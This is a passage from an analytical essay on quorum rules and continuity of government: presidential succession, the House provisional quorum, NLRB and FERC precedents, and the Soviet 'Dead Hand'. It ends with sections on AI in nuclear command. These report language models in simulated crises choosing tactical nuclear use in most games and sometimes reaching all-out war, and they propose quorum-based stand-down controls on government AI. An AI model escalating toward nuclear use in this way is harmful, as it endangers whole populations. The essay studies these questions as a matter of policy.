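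If congressional leaders do not count as "officers" under the Constitution, a Speaker who took over would have no valid claim. Missile crews could then receive orders from two people, each with a respectable legal argument for being president. The Continuity of Government Commission, a nonpartisan group convened by two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, wants Congress to remove its own leaders from the line. A report by John Fortier and Norman Ornstein, whose main points are reproduced on Election Law Blog, recommends succession by cabinet members alone and argues that this would bring clarity and stability in a crisis. Truman's point that a successor should be an elected official still has some force, particularly if an acting president might serve for three years. But the Commission has the better argument on the narrower question of whose orders the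 forces should obey.

### A president who is alive but cannot act

Incapacity is usually harder to establish than death because it is a matter of judgment, and the Twenty-fifth Amendment provides two ways to deal with it. Under section 3, a president who expects to be unable to serve, for example during surgery, can hand power to the vice president in writing and take it back later. Section 4 covers a president who cannot or will not do so. If the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments declare in writing to the leaders of Congress that the president is unable to serve, the vice president immediately becomes acting president.

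The president can send a declaration in reply and resume power unless the vice president and a majority of the cabinet object within four days. If they object, Congress must decide, normally within 21 days. Keeping the president out of power takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment is itself a quorum rule, and it requires the agreement of the vice president and a majority of the cabinet. With fifteen departments, eight secretaries must agree, so an attacker would have to remove eight to prevent a majority. Removing the vice president alone also blocks the procedure. Congress may pass a law that gives the cabinet's role to another body, but it cannot replace the vice president in the procedure.

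The worst case is an attack that leaves both the president and the vice president alive but unconscious. If both had died, the Speaker would take over. The 1947 Act also covers inability, but it does not specify who decides whether they are unable to serve. A Speaker who made that decision would become acting president as a result. The Speaker would also have to resign from Congress first, and would lose the acting presidency as soon as either the president or the vice president recovered. A scrupulous Speaker might well hesitate for a day or two, and even an hour's delay could matter.

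Nobody can begin the section 4 procedure while the vice presidency is vacant, either. The amendment allows a president to nominate a new vice president, but both houses of Congress must confirm the choice. If the attack has also left the House without a quorum, confirmation has to wait until the House can meet again.

### Legislatures and the quorum trap

A line of succession works for an office that one person holds, but a group that can act only together can lose its quorum. The House of Representatives has spent more time on this problem than almost any other body. The Constitution sets its quorum at a majority, which is 218 of 435 members, so losing 218 members is enough to stop all business. The House cannot appoint substitutes, because only elected members may serve. Roll Call's *What happens if we do die?* (2026) explains that each vacancy requires a special election, which can take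 months.

The method of counting makes injuries more disruptive than deaths. Under long-standing practice, the total from which the House calculates its majority includes every member who is elected, sworn and living. A death reduces the total, but an injury does not. Rogers (2022), in *Written Statement*, told a House committee about this "quorum trap". He had been general counsel of the Rules Committee when the House devised its answer, so he was defending work he had helped to do. The first three rows of this table use his numbers:

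| What has happened | Total used for the quorum | Quorum | Members able to attend | Can the House act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 incapacitated | 435 | 218 | 260 | Yes |
| 300 incapacitated | 435 | 218 | 135 | No |
| 225 killed | 210 | 106 | 210 | Yes |
| 300 incapacitated, 2005 rule in effect | 135 | 68 | 135 | Yes, after a delay |

The House could meet after an attack that killed 300 members, once officials had confirmed the deaths, but not after one that put 300 in hospital. Missing members cause the same problem as injured ones, because officials can't subtract them from the total used to calculate the quorum until they are known to be dead.

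After the attacks of September 2001, a bipartisan task force tried to write a rule for incapacitated members but could not agree on what incapacity meant. John Eisold, the physician to Congress, told a hearing that incapacity was a "subjective judgment" that people without medical training would have to make with medical advice. According to Roll Call's *Dreier Calls Quorum Change a Priority* (2004), David Dreier, the chairman of the Rules Committee, proposed avoiding the question by counting the members who turned up.

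### The 2005 rule, step by step

The House adopted Dreier's approach in January 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Procedures in the 109th Congress* (2005) describes four steps, which the House must take in order and without adjourning in between:

1. Once a vote or roll call has shown that there is no quorum, members vote on a motion to compel absent colleagues to attend. The motion can fail, and the procedure still continues.
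2. The House calls the roll for a total of 72 hours, not counting recesses, and still has no quorum.
3. The Sergeant-at-Arms, the House's chief security officer, gives the Speaker and the two party leaders a report that attributes the missing quorum to an attack, natural disaster, contagion or similar calamity. It lists the vacant seats and the members who are incapacitated, stranded or unaccounted for. The Speaker announces what it contains, and nobody can appeal.
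4. The House calls the roll for another 24 hours, again without reaching a quorum.

The number of members who answer the last call then becomes the "provisional number of the House", and a majority of that number is a quorum. Latecomers raise the number as they arrive. Once a normal quorum has gathered, the provisional number no longer applies.

The designers worried a good deal about false alarms. John Sullivan, then deputy parliamentarian, told the 2004 hearing that "You have to really try to get into this machine." He considered the main protection to be the motion to adjourn, which a majority of those present can pass during either long call, and the whole process then starts over. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* also protects absent members by barring a House running on its provisional number from vacating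 the seat of a colleague who is healthy but unable to reach the chamber.

These checks take at least 96 hours. That is probably acceptable for emergency spending, the sort of business Fortier has in mind when he argues that Congress must be ready to act, but far too long for deciding how to respond to missiles in flight. A body with only hours or minutes to decide could use the same sequence, but it would have to shorten the calls drastically, leaving living members much less time to appear.

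### The objection about a handful of survivors

When the rule reached the floor on 4 January 2005, Brian Baird, a Democrat from Washington state, objected that it broke the Constitution that members had just sworn to uphold. He argued that the Constitution permits fewer than a majority to adjourn and to compel others to attend, but that the rule would let "potentially only a handful" of members pass laws, declare war and impeach the president (Congressional Record, 2005).

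The arithmetic supports his claim. If 100 members answer the final call, 51 make a quorum and 26 of those can pass a bill. If five answer, three make a quorum and two can pass a bill. The rule sets no minimum, although an old precedent in the House manual might unintentionally create one. Under that precedent, the Speaker does not entertain a motion to compel attendance when fewer than 15 members are present, and the procedure begins with that motion. The Congressional Research Service, however, reads the rule as satisfied when the motion fails for lack of 15 votes. The presiding officer would presumably have to choose between these readings during the catastrophe.

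Jerrold Nadler, a Democrat from New York, raised the related objection that ignoring living members amounted to expelling them without the required two-thirds vote. He gave the example of 400 members answering the call and the Speaker then setting the quorum at 200. This was less convincing because 400 members are already a quorum, so the rule could not take effect. In a House with no vacancies, the rule applies only when 217 or fewer members appear, so the provisional quorum can never exceed 109, well below the 200 in his example.

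Dreier replied with a statement by Walter Dellinger, a former solicitor general, who found it inconceivable that a Constitution written to provide for the common defence would leave the country unable to act when the danger was greatest. Dellinger had also told the 2004 hearing that the House should settle the matter in advance, while nobody knew which party would benefit. The second point seems to me stronger for any body that needs a fallback, because survivors who write the rules after an attack will know whom each rule favours.

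Rogers also cites *United States v. Ballin* (1892), in which the Supreme Court let the Speaker count members who had refused to answer a quorum call. The Court held that the House could choose any reasonably certain method of establishing that a majority was present. The case helps Rogers less than he suggests, because counting silent members raised the count of members present, whereas the 2005 rule lowers the number required.

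No court has settled the argument. The Speaker declined to rule on Baird's objection, as Speakers always do on constitutional questions, and the House voted 224 to 192 to go ahead. It then adopted the whole rules package by 220 to 195. Baird tried to repeal the provision that May through *H. Res. 284* (2005). The Congressional Research Service doubted whether a member could sue before the House had used the rule, and Marquette (2020) reported in *What's in a House quorum?* that nobody had yet triggered or challenged it. The first test would therefore come after a disaster, perhaps over whether a declaration of war was valid.

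A provisional House would still need the Senate and the president to make law, which limits what a few survivors could do. But nothing in the rule prevents it from electing a Speaker, who under the 1947 Act could displace a cabinet member acting as president. If 100 members answered the call and 51 voted, 26 representatives could in effect choose the president. Brookings' *Preface* to the Commission's 2003 report notes more generally that the continuity of Congress affects the presidency, because congressional leaders are in the line of succession.

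### Substitutes or elections

The Commission would repeal the provisional quorum, which it considers "both unconstitutional and unwise", and keep the House close to full size instead. Shalala (2022), the Commission's co-chair, set out the plan in *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress*. Each member would provide a list of possible replacements, and if the member died, someone from that list would serve until a special election. This system would require a constitutional amendment.

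The Commission first concentrated on mass deaths, but its later report called for a temporary replacement after every death. Officials might not know for some time after an attack how many members had died, so a rule that took effect only after a certain number of deaths could be hard to apply. Replacing every member who dies also removes a reason to kill members of one party to change the majority. Baird told Roll Call that a semi-automatic pistol holds more bullets than it would take to change control of both chambers.

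Incapacitated members would get substitutes only if more than half of a chamber were dead or incapacitated. An incapacitated member could return immediately by declaring themselves able to serve. This would avoid a medical dispute over who has recovered, but it would mean trusting a sick member's own opinion.

Rogers objects that voters have elected every person who has ever served in the House, which is true of no other part of the federal government. He warns that if the House had substitutes, an appointed president, Senate and House might all be making decisions in the same crisis. Most members sided with him in June 2004, when Baird's amendment failed by 63 to 353.

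Congress passed a law that generally requires states to hold special elections within 49 days of the Speaker's announcement that the House has more than 100 vacancies. Parties have ten days to nominate candidates. The House rejected a proposal to allow 60 days for the elections. In 2024, however, the Government Accountability Office reported that some state officials did not know about the law, and that some who did doubted they could meet the deadline. Even if every state met it, the surviving members would govern for about seven weeks while many districts had no representative.

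Substitutes would keep every district represented in the House, but voters would not have chosen all of them. A provisional quorum avoids that problem because it includes only elected members, but it may leave most of the country without a vote. Rogers's objection would matter little for a command quorum of appointed officials, since nobody elected them.

The dispute has barely moved since. William Timmons, a Republican from South Carolina, reintroduced an amendment in July 2026, but Ornstein told Roll Call that he saw no champions for it in Congress. Molly Reynolds of Brookings blamed the incentives, because the work is politically difficult and, ideally, nobody will ever see its benefit.

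### Two members left out of five

The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and a quorum of three. At the end of 2007 it was about to fall to two members, the same situation as the 3-of-5 quorum with two survivors. The Board thought it had found a lawful way for the two to continue its work.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010) concerned a delegation of power by the National Labor Relations Board. The law allowed the Board to delegate all its powers to a group of three or more members, and two members counted as a quorum of such a group. On 20 December 2007, the four remaining members delegated all the Board's powers to a group of three, effective 28 December. One of the three left when his appointment expired on 31 December. The other two, Wilma Liebman and Peter Schaumber, then acted as a quorum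 of the group for 27 months and decided almost 600 cases. Two of the decisions went against the company New Process Steel, which challenged the two members' authority.

The company won by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, held that the group had to keep three members for the delegation to stay valid. Otherwise the Board could include a third member for one minute before her term ended, and two people could then use its full powers indefinitely. He thought Congress would have used plain language if it had wanted a two-member Board. Two members of a full group could still decide a case when the third had a conflict of interest, but they could not continue once the third seat was empty.

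Justice Anthony Kennedy's dissent relied on the statute's wording, which provided that a vacancy should not impair the right of the remaining members to exercise the Board's powers. In his view, a quorum sets the minimum number of members needed to act when others are absent, whatever the reason for their absence. He accepted that Congress had probably not expected two members to run the Board for so long, but he thought it even clearer that Congress had not wanted the Board to stop work altogether.

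The Board had acted in good faith. It had made the delegation while it still had a quorum and had relied on an opinion from the Justice Department. Five federal appeals courts had read the law as Kennedy did. Yet for more than two years employers and unions received orders from people who had no power to give them. In a labour dispute, a court can correct such a mistake by sending the case back. The ruling does not establish a general principle that two survivors can never act, since Stevens said Congress could easily allow it. Its practical lesson for drafters of quorum rules is to state what happens to delegated powers when members disappear, because intelligent lawyers will otherwise disagree about it.

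The Board had also tried the alternative of issuing no decisions while it had only two members, for about two months in 1993 and 1994 and for a month in 2001 and 2002.

### Devolving a limited part of the job

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate trade in electricity and natural gas, also has five seats and a quorum of three. By early 2017 it had only three commissioners, and one of them, Norman Bay, was leaving. On 3 February, his last day, the three issued *Agency Operations in the Absence of a Quorum* (2017). They gave some additional authority to the staff instead of trying to preserve the commission's full powers in the two who would remain.

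This was devolution without a move to another site. According to Troutman Sanders (2017), a law firm, FERC staff could accept and suspend certain filings, including those on electricity and gas rates, and let them take effect subject to refund and further orders from the commission. A company could start charging a new rate, for example, but might have to pay customers back. Under the order, these acceptances would not restrict what the commissioners could do once they regained a quorum.

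The terms for returning authority were equally clear. FERC's *Commission Delegates Authority to Staff in Absence of Quorum* (2017) announced that the extra powers would begin on 4 February and end no later than 14 days after the commission regained its quorum. The commissioners could end them sooner. The staff kept the powers they had held before the order.

| | Labor board, 2007 | FERC, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
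| Who received the authority | A group of three members, soon reduced to two | Staff |
| What they received | All the board's powers | Specified additional powers |
| When it ended | When the board had three members again | Within 14 days of a restored quorum |
| Could the full body revisit the decisions? | The two issued final decisions | Yes, the order reserved that right |

Even this cautious arrangement left some legal doubt. In *New Process Steel* the Supreme Court expressly avoided deciding whether powers delegated to staff survive the loss of a quorum, but said its ruling cast no doubt on the labor board's earlier delegations of that kind. According to JD Supra's *The Validity of Substantive Delegation Orders by FERC Staff*, the uncertainty mattered to businesses because lenders often want a formal legal opinion that a company has valid permission for a transaction, and lawyers might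 hesitate to give one when a court could still strike down the staff's order.

FERC could hand over part of its work because it could separate decisions it could later reverse from those it could not. For example, a restored commission can order a refund. Military command has less work that it can hand over this way, though routine supply and maintenance orders would qualify, as would keeping an AI system running on work already approved. A launch order would not qualify, nor would a change to an AI system that its overseers could no longer undo.

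## The case for a dead hand, from Perimeter to AI proposals

Predelegation and succession work only if someone with authority survives an attack and reaches the forces. Soviet planners in the 1970s were not confident that anyone would, so they designed Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to send the launch order after the leaders were dead. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from retired officers and engineers. They agree that rockets would have carried the order but disagree about whether a person had to approve it.

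### Why Soviet planners built Perimeter

The main motive was fear of decapitation. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of his book *The Dead Hand*, that Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev (in power 1964-1982) onward worried that American missiles could kill them within minutes. The same fear appears in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with retired Soviet officials. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that virtually all of these officials had believed the United States was preparing to strike first.

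American deployments in the 1980s made the fear worse. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence department, said that the Pershing II missiles in Europe could not reach most Soviet missiles. He concluded that their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

Planners may also have doubted that a living leader would act. At a command exercise in 1972, Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when someone asked him to push a button, and that he asked his defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise". Brezhnev was largely inactive after a massive stroke in January 1976. A way to retaliate without him would have had obvious appeal, though nothing in these accounts ties his health to the design of Perimeter.

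By the late 1960s, Soviet political leaders were pressing the military to make retaliation possible after an attack, through stronger silos, better warning and rockets that could transmit orders. Work on Perimeter followed in the 1970s. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on military radio, later took on perfecting what West Hawaii Today (2012) describes as a troubled, partly automatic system. The Soviet Union tested it in November 1984 and put it on combat duty in 1985.

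### How the system worked

Bruce Blair, who had earlier studied the weaknesses of American nuclear command for Congress, described the system publicly in October 1993. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. Hoffman later described the bunker crew in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). Together the two accounts give this sequence:

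1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that normally prevent lower ranks from launching missiles.
2. Sensors watch for signs of nuclear explosions, such as seismic shock.
3. Other equipment checks whether the bunker is still in contact with the General Staff.
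4. Three or four duty officers, in a concrete globe deep underground, go through a checklist. Is the system switched on? Has all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders stopped? Is there evidence of nuclear strikes? If all three answers are yes, the officers have the authority to retaliate.
5. A buried low-frequency antenna transmits the launch order and codes to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
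6. The command rockets take off and broadcast the order to the missile fields below them during a flight of about 30 minutes. The missiles there launch without any action by their own crews.

The 1984 test ran the whole chain through to a launch. The General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the radio station ordered a command rocket to take off from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18, a large long-range missile, in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 then flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but they looked like an ordinary missile test.

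The US Air Force had a command rocket called the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which put a radio package on a Minuteman missile so that Strategic Air Command could still transmit orders after an attack. Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet General Staff officer from 1964 to 1990, said that the Americans had theirs first and the Soviet Union then built the same type. His interviewer replied that in the American version somebody had to push a button to launch the rocket. A command rocket on its own only replaces broken communication links. If the leaders are dead, the system also needs a rule for when to send the order and who may send it.

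The United States met that need with predelegation. Blair thought this amounted to an American doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". The conditions for retaliating were much the same in both countries. Blair wrote that predelegation had lasted until at least the mid-1980s, well beyond the 1968 revisions, and presumed it was still in force in 1993. He added that the American military held all the codes it needed for an all-out attack. The two countries differed more in who held the authority. The United States gave it to senior commanders, while the Soviet system, as Hoffman describes it, relied on a few duty officers with a checklist.

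### The dispute over the trigger

General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines in December 1992 that a fully automatic system existed. According to Hines and colleagues' record, a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. The system would launch every remaining missile even if all leaders and command centres were gone. The command rockets stood in silos built to withstand more than twice the pressure that ordinary missile silos could.

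Nine months later, Hines raised the same subject with Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than 30 years building and testing missiles and related systems. Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, and that his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from September 1984, then rejected it. According to Surikov, whose account also appears in Hines and colleagues, Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, who had told Hines that the system existed.

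| Source | Account of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Fully automatic and in place, but switched on only in a crisis |
| Surikov, 1993 | Designed, then rejected and never built |
| Danilevich | Considered, but abandoned as too dangerous and unreliable |
| Kataev | The Dead Hand was one of two ways to trigger the command rockets |
| Blair, 1993 | A small team carries out mechanical procedures, and the rest is automatic |
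| Hoffman, 2009 | The Soviets planned full automation but kept officers in the bunker |

All of these accounts are compatible with command rockets that people could launch. They differ on whether there was also an automatic trigger. Surikov is probably a better witness on this than Korobushin, because he was admitting that his own design came to nothing. Danilevich, who worked on the military side, also said that the Soviets had dropped the idea. Korobushin may have been describing a design as though it were in service, or he may have preferred the Americans to believe in it. The Soviets may also have decided later to build the trigger without Surikov hearing about it.

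The records are too thin to settle the matter. Mishulovich prepared the Korobushin record from notes, and Hines did the same for Surikov, so neither key conversation survives as a tape transcript. The interviewers tried to question officials separately to keep them from influencing one another, but Kataev joined in Korobushin's interview, which took place in Kataev's office, so their accounts are not fully independent. Burr and Savranskaya also point out that memories are selective and that time distorts them, although interviews can explain why officials made a decision when documents often do not.

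American tracking of the two missiles in 1984 is more solid evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory. It fits Blair's account of a command rocket and a combat missile, but it cannot show whether an officer or a sensor started the launch. When Blair published his article, The Independent reported that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but by no means impossible. Much of his claim looks stronger now that interviews with Soviet insiders are public, but the interviews leave open whether the crew could refuse to launch.

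Whether the officers in the bunker can refuse to launch matters more than how many of them there are. In Blair's account a small team had procedures to carry out, while in Hoffman's the officers were "empowered" to retaliate. An officer who must launch once three conditions are met adds little to an automatic system, because a real check requires the freedom to stop and ask whether the explosions might have another cause.

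People also had to decide to switch the system on. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off by accident, Korobushin replied that it was off and would be activated only in a crisis. That helps only if crises are rare and short. Kataev said in the same interview that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and organized night shifts so that someone was always on duty. If such a period counted as a crisis, a dead hand might have stayed on for years.

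### The argument that it buys time

The best argument for Perimeter is that leaders who are sure of retaliation do not have to act on a doubtful warning. Korobushin said that Soviet satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but that the Soviets did not consider it confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. Leaders who expect to lose their forces or their lives in those 14 minutes have a strong reason to launch, but a weaker one if they believe their forces will retaliate anyway.

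A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let q be the probability that a warning is real, V the value a leader places on being able to retaliate, C the harm of launching because of a false alarm, and r the probability that the dead hand works. Assume that without it, waiting would make retaliation impossible. The leader then gains from launching early only if

q × (1 − r) × V > (1 − q) × C.

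Suppose V and C are equal. With no dead hand, r is zero and the leader launches once the chance of a real attack passes 50%. If the dead hand is 90% reliable, that threshold rises to about 91%. Most leaders would presumably consider an unprovoked nuclear war far worse than a failure to retaliate, which would raise both thresholds, but the dead hand would still make waiting more attractive.

A former official who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission described a procedure that fits this argument. Early warning allowed the leaders to issue a preliminary command to prepare the forces, but the order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A false alarm alone therefore could not lead to a launch, but the Soviet Union would have to absorb the first explosions before it responded.

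Other testimony is harder to reconcile with such patience. Korobushin said the control systems he managed were meant mainly to launch as soon as they detected an enemy launch. Missiles could be ready in 60 seconds, and an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Even if the leaders took more than 10 minutes to decide, he thought, there would be time to launch before the first explosion. Surikov went further, saying the basic Soviet posture was to strike first because knowledgeable people did not trust their command systems and missiles to survive an attack. If he was right, officials with serious doubts about r would have had little reason to wait. In a later interview, Vladimir Putin described a response to attack that looks like launch on warning, although his description may not match Russian procedures.

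None of this defeats the argument, because a dead hand can give leaders a reason to wait even if some would not act on it. But it makes Perimeter's existence poor evidence that Soviet leaders were actually more patient.

The extra time could also help a quorum. Danilevich believed that automatic systems had become unnecessary because modern warning systems and missiles that could launch within seconds left enough time for "a whole quorum of decision makers" to gather, rather than only one or two minutes. A reliable fallback might also give a quorum time to gather, since its members would not have to finish their discussion before the missiles landed. They would have to trust the fallback more than they feared it, and they would still have to decide beforehand when to switch it on.

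### False triggers and secrecy

Danilevich himself objected to automation because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. Requiring three conditions makes this less likely, but by less than it would if the conditions were independent. If false evidence of an explosion and a false loss of contact each had an independent 1% chance of occurring during a crisis, both would occur in only one crisis in 10,000. But a single event, such as a nuclear accident near Moscow or one missile from a third country, could both shake the ground and cut the communication lines. Any fallback can mistake silent leaders for dead ones, but a dead hand is especially vulnerable to this error because so few people can correct it.

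The size of the response makes a false trigger worse. Korobushin's version would have launched everything that remained, and Blair also wrote of a massive salvo. President Johnson's advisers had removed a similar rule from the American predelegation instructions in 1968 because an attack might be small or accidental. Blair wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, which is when the General Staff would activate the system. He wanted both countries to take their missiles off alert and remove their warheads, and an American president to revoke predelegation.

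Secrecy is as much a problem for deterrence here as it was with predelegation. Soviet leaders hid a system built to make retaliation possible without them, and Washington apparently saw nothing special in the 1984 test. Korobushin told Hines about the system in December 1992 and Blair told the public in October 1993, both after the Soviet Union had dissolved. While the system was secret, Soviet officials made a point of threatening massive retaliation if the Americans used even one nuclear weapon. Danilevich said that this was propaganda, and that after a small American strike the leaders would have met to discuss what to do.

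This secrecy badly weakens the claim that Perimeter deterred an American attack. It does not weaken the argument that the system bought time, because only the Soviet leaders had to know it existed.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need a system similar to Perimeter. The American command system dates from a time when missiles launched from deep inside Soviet territory left time to react. They wrote that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI are reducing that time, and that the system may become too slow for a president to make a considered decision and transmit orders. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarized their solution as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button.

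Supporters of automation can also argue that it strengthens deterrence. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. An enemy might expect a shocked president to hesitate, but would have less reason to expect this of a machine. An American system would presumably also be public, which would avoid Perimeter's secrecy problem. However, greater credibility helps only if the machine never acts on a mistake, because human hesitation also prevents launches on false alarms.

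In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied within a month that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue". He acknowledged the pressures on the United States, whose adversaries were improving their arsenals as it prepared to spend about $1 trillion over three decades modernizing its own. The United States was therefore already putting money and technology into the problem without having decided to let a machine order a launch.

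The proposal also conflates two problems that need different solutions: a president may have too little time before missiles land, and no president may be left afterwards. Perimeter dealt with the second. An American system that also waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact would need survivable sensors and radios much more than AI, and it would not help a living president respond faster. A system that acted before impact would rely on warnings alone. It would take the decision away from a president who might still be alive and on the telephone, rather than serve as a fallback for a dead one. It would also give up the main benefit of a dead hand, which is that nobody has to act on a warning that could be false.

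### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested how AI models handle decisions of this kind. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had an explicit deadline and nine did not.

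On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them without numerical rankings. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or a breakdown in communication, and informed only that model.

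At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The figures for each model were:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulated accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. None of the models picked any of the eight options involving concession or surrender. The mildest choice they made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

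GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when there was a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne warns that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the story. Even so, the result suggests that a model's caution in calm conditions may not carry over to an emergency. A system for nuclear retaliation would have to work under severe time pressure.

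*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 9,514 prompts, repeating each prompt five times. The prompts were built from 151 scenarios by specialists in international relations. In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often when advising North Korea, although the situations were otherwise identical.

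Some of the inconsistency comes from the test itself, because the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary and shuffled the options each time. An engineer could make a real system more repeatable, but it might then give the same bad answer every time, or still react strongly to a detail that should not matter.

Neither study shows how a real dead hand would behave. Payne's models competed with an opponent for territory, in roles that included a risk-taking leader. They did not have to judge from sensor data and lost communications whether their own government had been destroyed. The accidents in his games could only make matters worse, and 21 games are too few to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. The multiple-choice answers in Jensen and colleagues' test resemble a launch procedure even less. Perimeter's checklist needed no strategic reasoning, so the results bear mainly on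 proposals to let a general-purpose model exercise judgment. Payne wrote that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions," but Lowther and McGiffin came fairly close to proposing this before today's language models existed.

### What a promise of human control covers

According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have promised, in varying words, to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. The other two nuclear-armed states, North Korea and Israel, have not.

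A promise like this clearly rules out an AI system that chooses for itself when to start a nuclear war, but it is less clear whether it rules out a dead hand. In Hoffman's version of Perimeter, officers in the bunker authorize the launch, so Russia could keep the system and still claim that humans were in control. Even Korobushin's automatic version begins with a human decision to switch it on. A government could argue that, by switching it on, its leaders had decided to retaliate if attacked, much as a British prime minister does in a letter of last resort.

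That argument stretches the idea of control a long way. Like the prime minister, the people who activate the system decide before they know anything about the attack, and may be dead by the time anyone knows about it. A promise meant to exclude such a system would have to require a living person to approve the launch after the explosions, with the right to refuse.

The promises also allow AI to influence a decision that a person formally makes. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers. If the officers in a bunker could learn only from software that contact was lost and an attack confirmed, their approval would add little to the software's assessment.

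## The case for having no single successor

After a decapitation attack, a predelegated general, a newly sworn-in president or a fully automatic Perimeter could each order nuclear retaliation alone. Two other fallbacks avoid giving that power to one person or machine. A stand-down stops high-consequence functions until a lawful quorum exists again. Refilling here means replacing each lost member with one of that seat's own alternates.

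There are precedents both for suspending a body's powers when it loses its quorum and for refilling its seats. The National Labor Relations Board stood down twice when it had only two members. A coded lock on a nuclear weapon similarly prevents its use if everyone who knows the code is dead. The Continuity of Government Commission's plan would refill Congress with substitute members, whereas the House's provisional quorum reduces the number of votes required.

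### What a stand-down would stop

The main argument for a stand-down is that killing members of the quorum would not help anyone take control. A would-be dictator who killed three members of a 3-of-5 quorum would face an AI system that refused every high-consequence order. Under succession or predelegation, the same killings might put one of the dictator's allies in charge. But a foreign enemy might be satisfied with paralysis, so whether a stand-down invites attack depends on how much the country loses when the AI stops.

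In 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal covered in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that followed it would not accept two approvals when three were required. But the draft sets a default for how a model behaves, while a quorum rule must also settle who approves an order and who replaces them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

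Stopping everything would be reckless, since the same AI might be running power stations or guiding aircraft. FERC's 2017 order suggests a better dividing line, because it gave staff only decisions that the commissioners could later revisit. One way to apply that idea to government AI, though not an established standard, would be to stop attacks and preparations for them, such as unlocking weapons. Mass arrests and other uses of force at home would also stop, as would any change to the AI's training, its permissions or the list of people who can command it. Medical systems, electricity, air traffic control, maintenance and record-keeping would continue.

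Defence is harder to classify. Shooting down an incoming missile cannot wait for new appointments, so the AI would need to keep doing it under rules the quorum had already approved. But "defence" can easily expand to include attacks on enemy territory, as Eisenhower saw when he objected to letting commanders strike an attacking force inside Soviet territory. A stand-down might therefore allow the AI to intercept incoming missiles and aircraft, but not to bomb the bases they came from.

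Operations already under way need their own rule, because the people who approved them can normally call them off, but nobody can once the quorum is gone. The safest course is probably for the AI to skip any irreversible steps it has not yet taken and bring the rest of the operation to a planned stopping point. Aircraft, for example, would return to base instead of switching off in mid-air.

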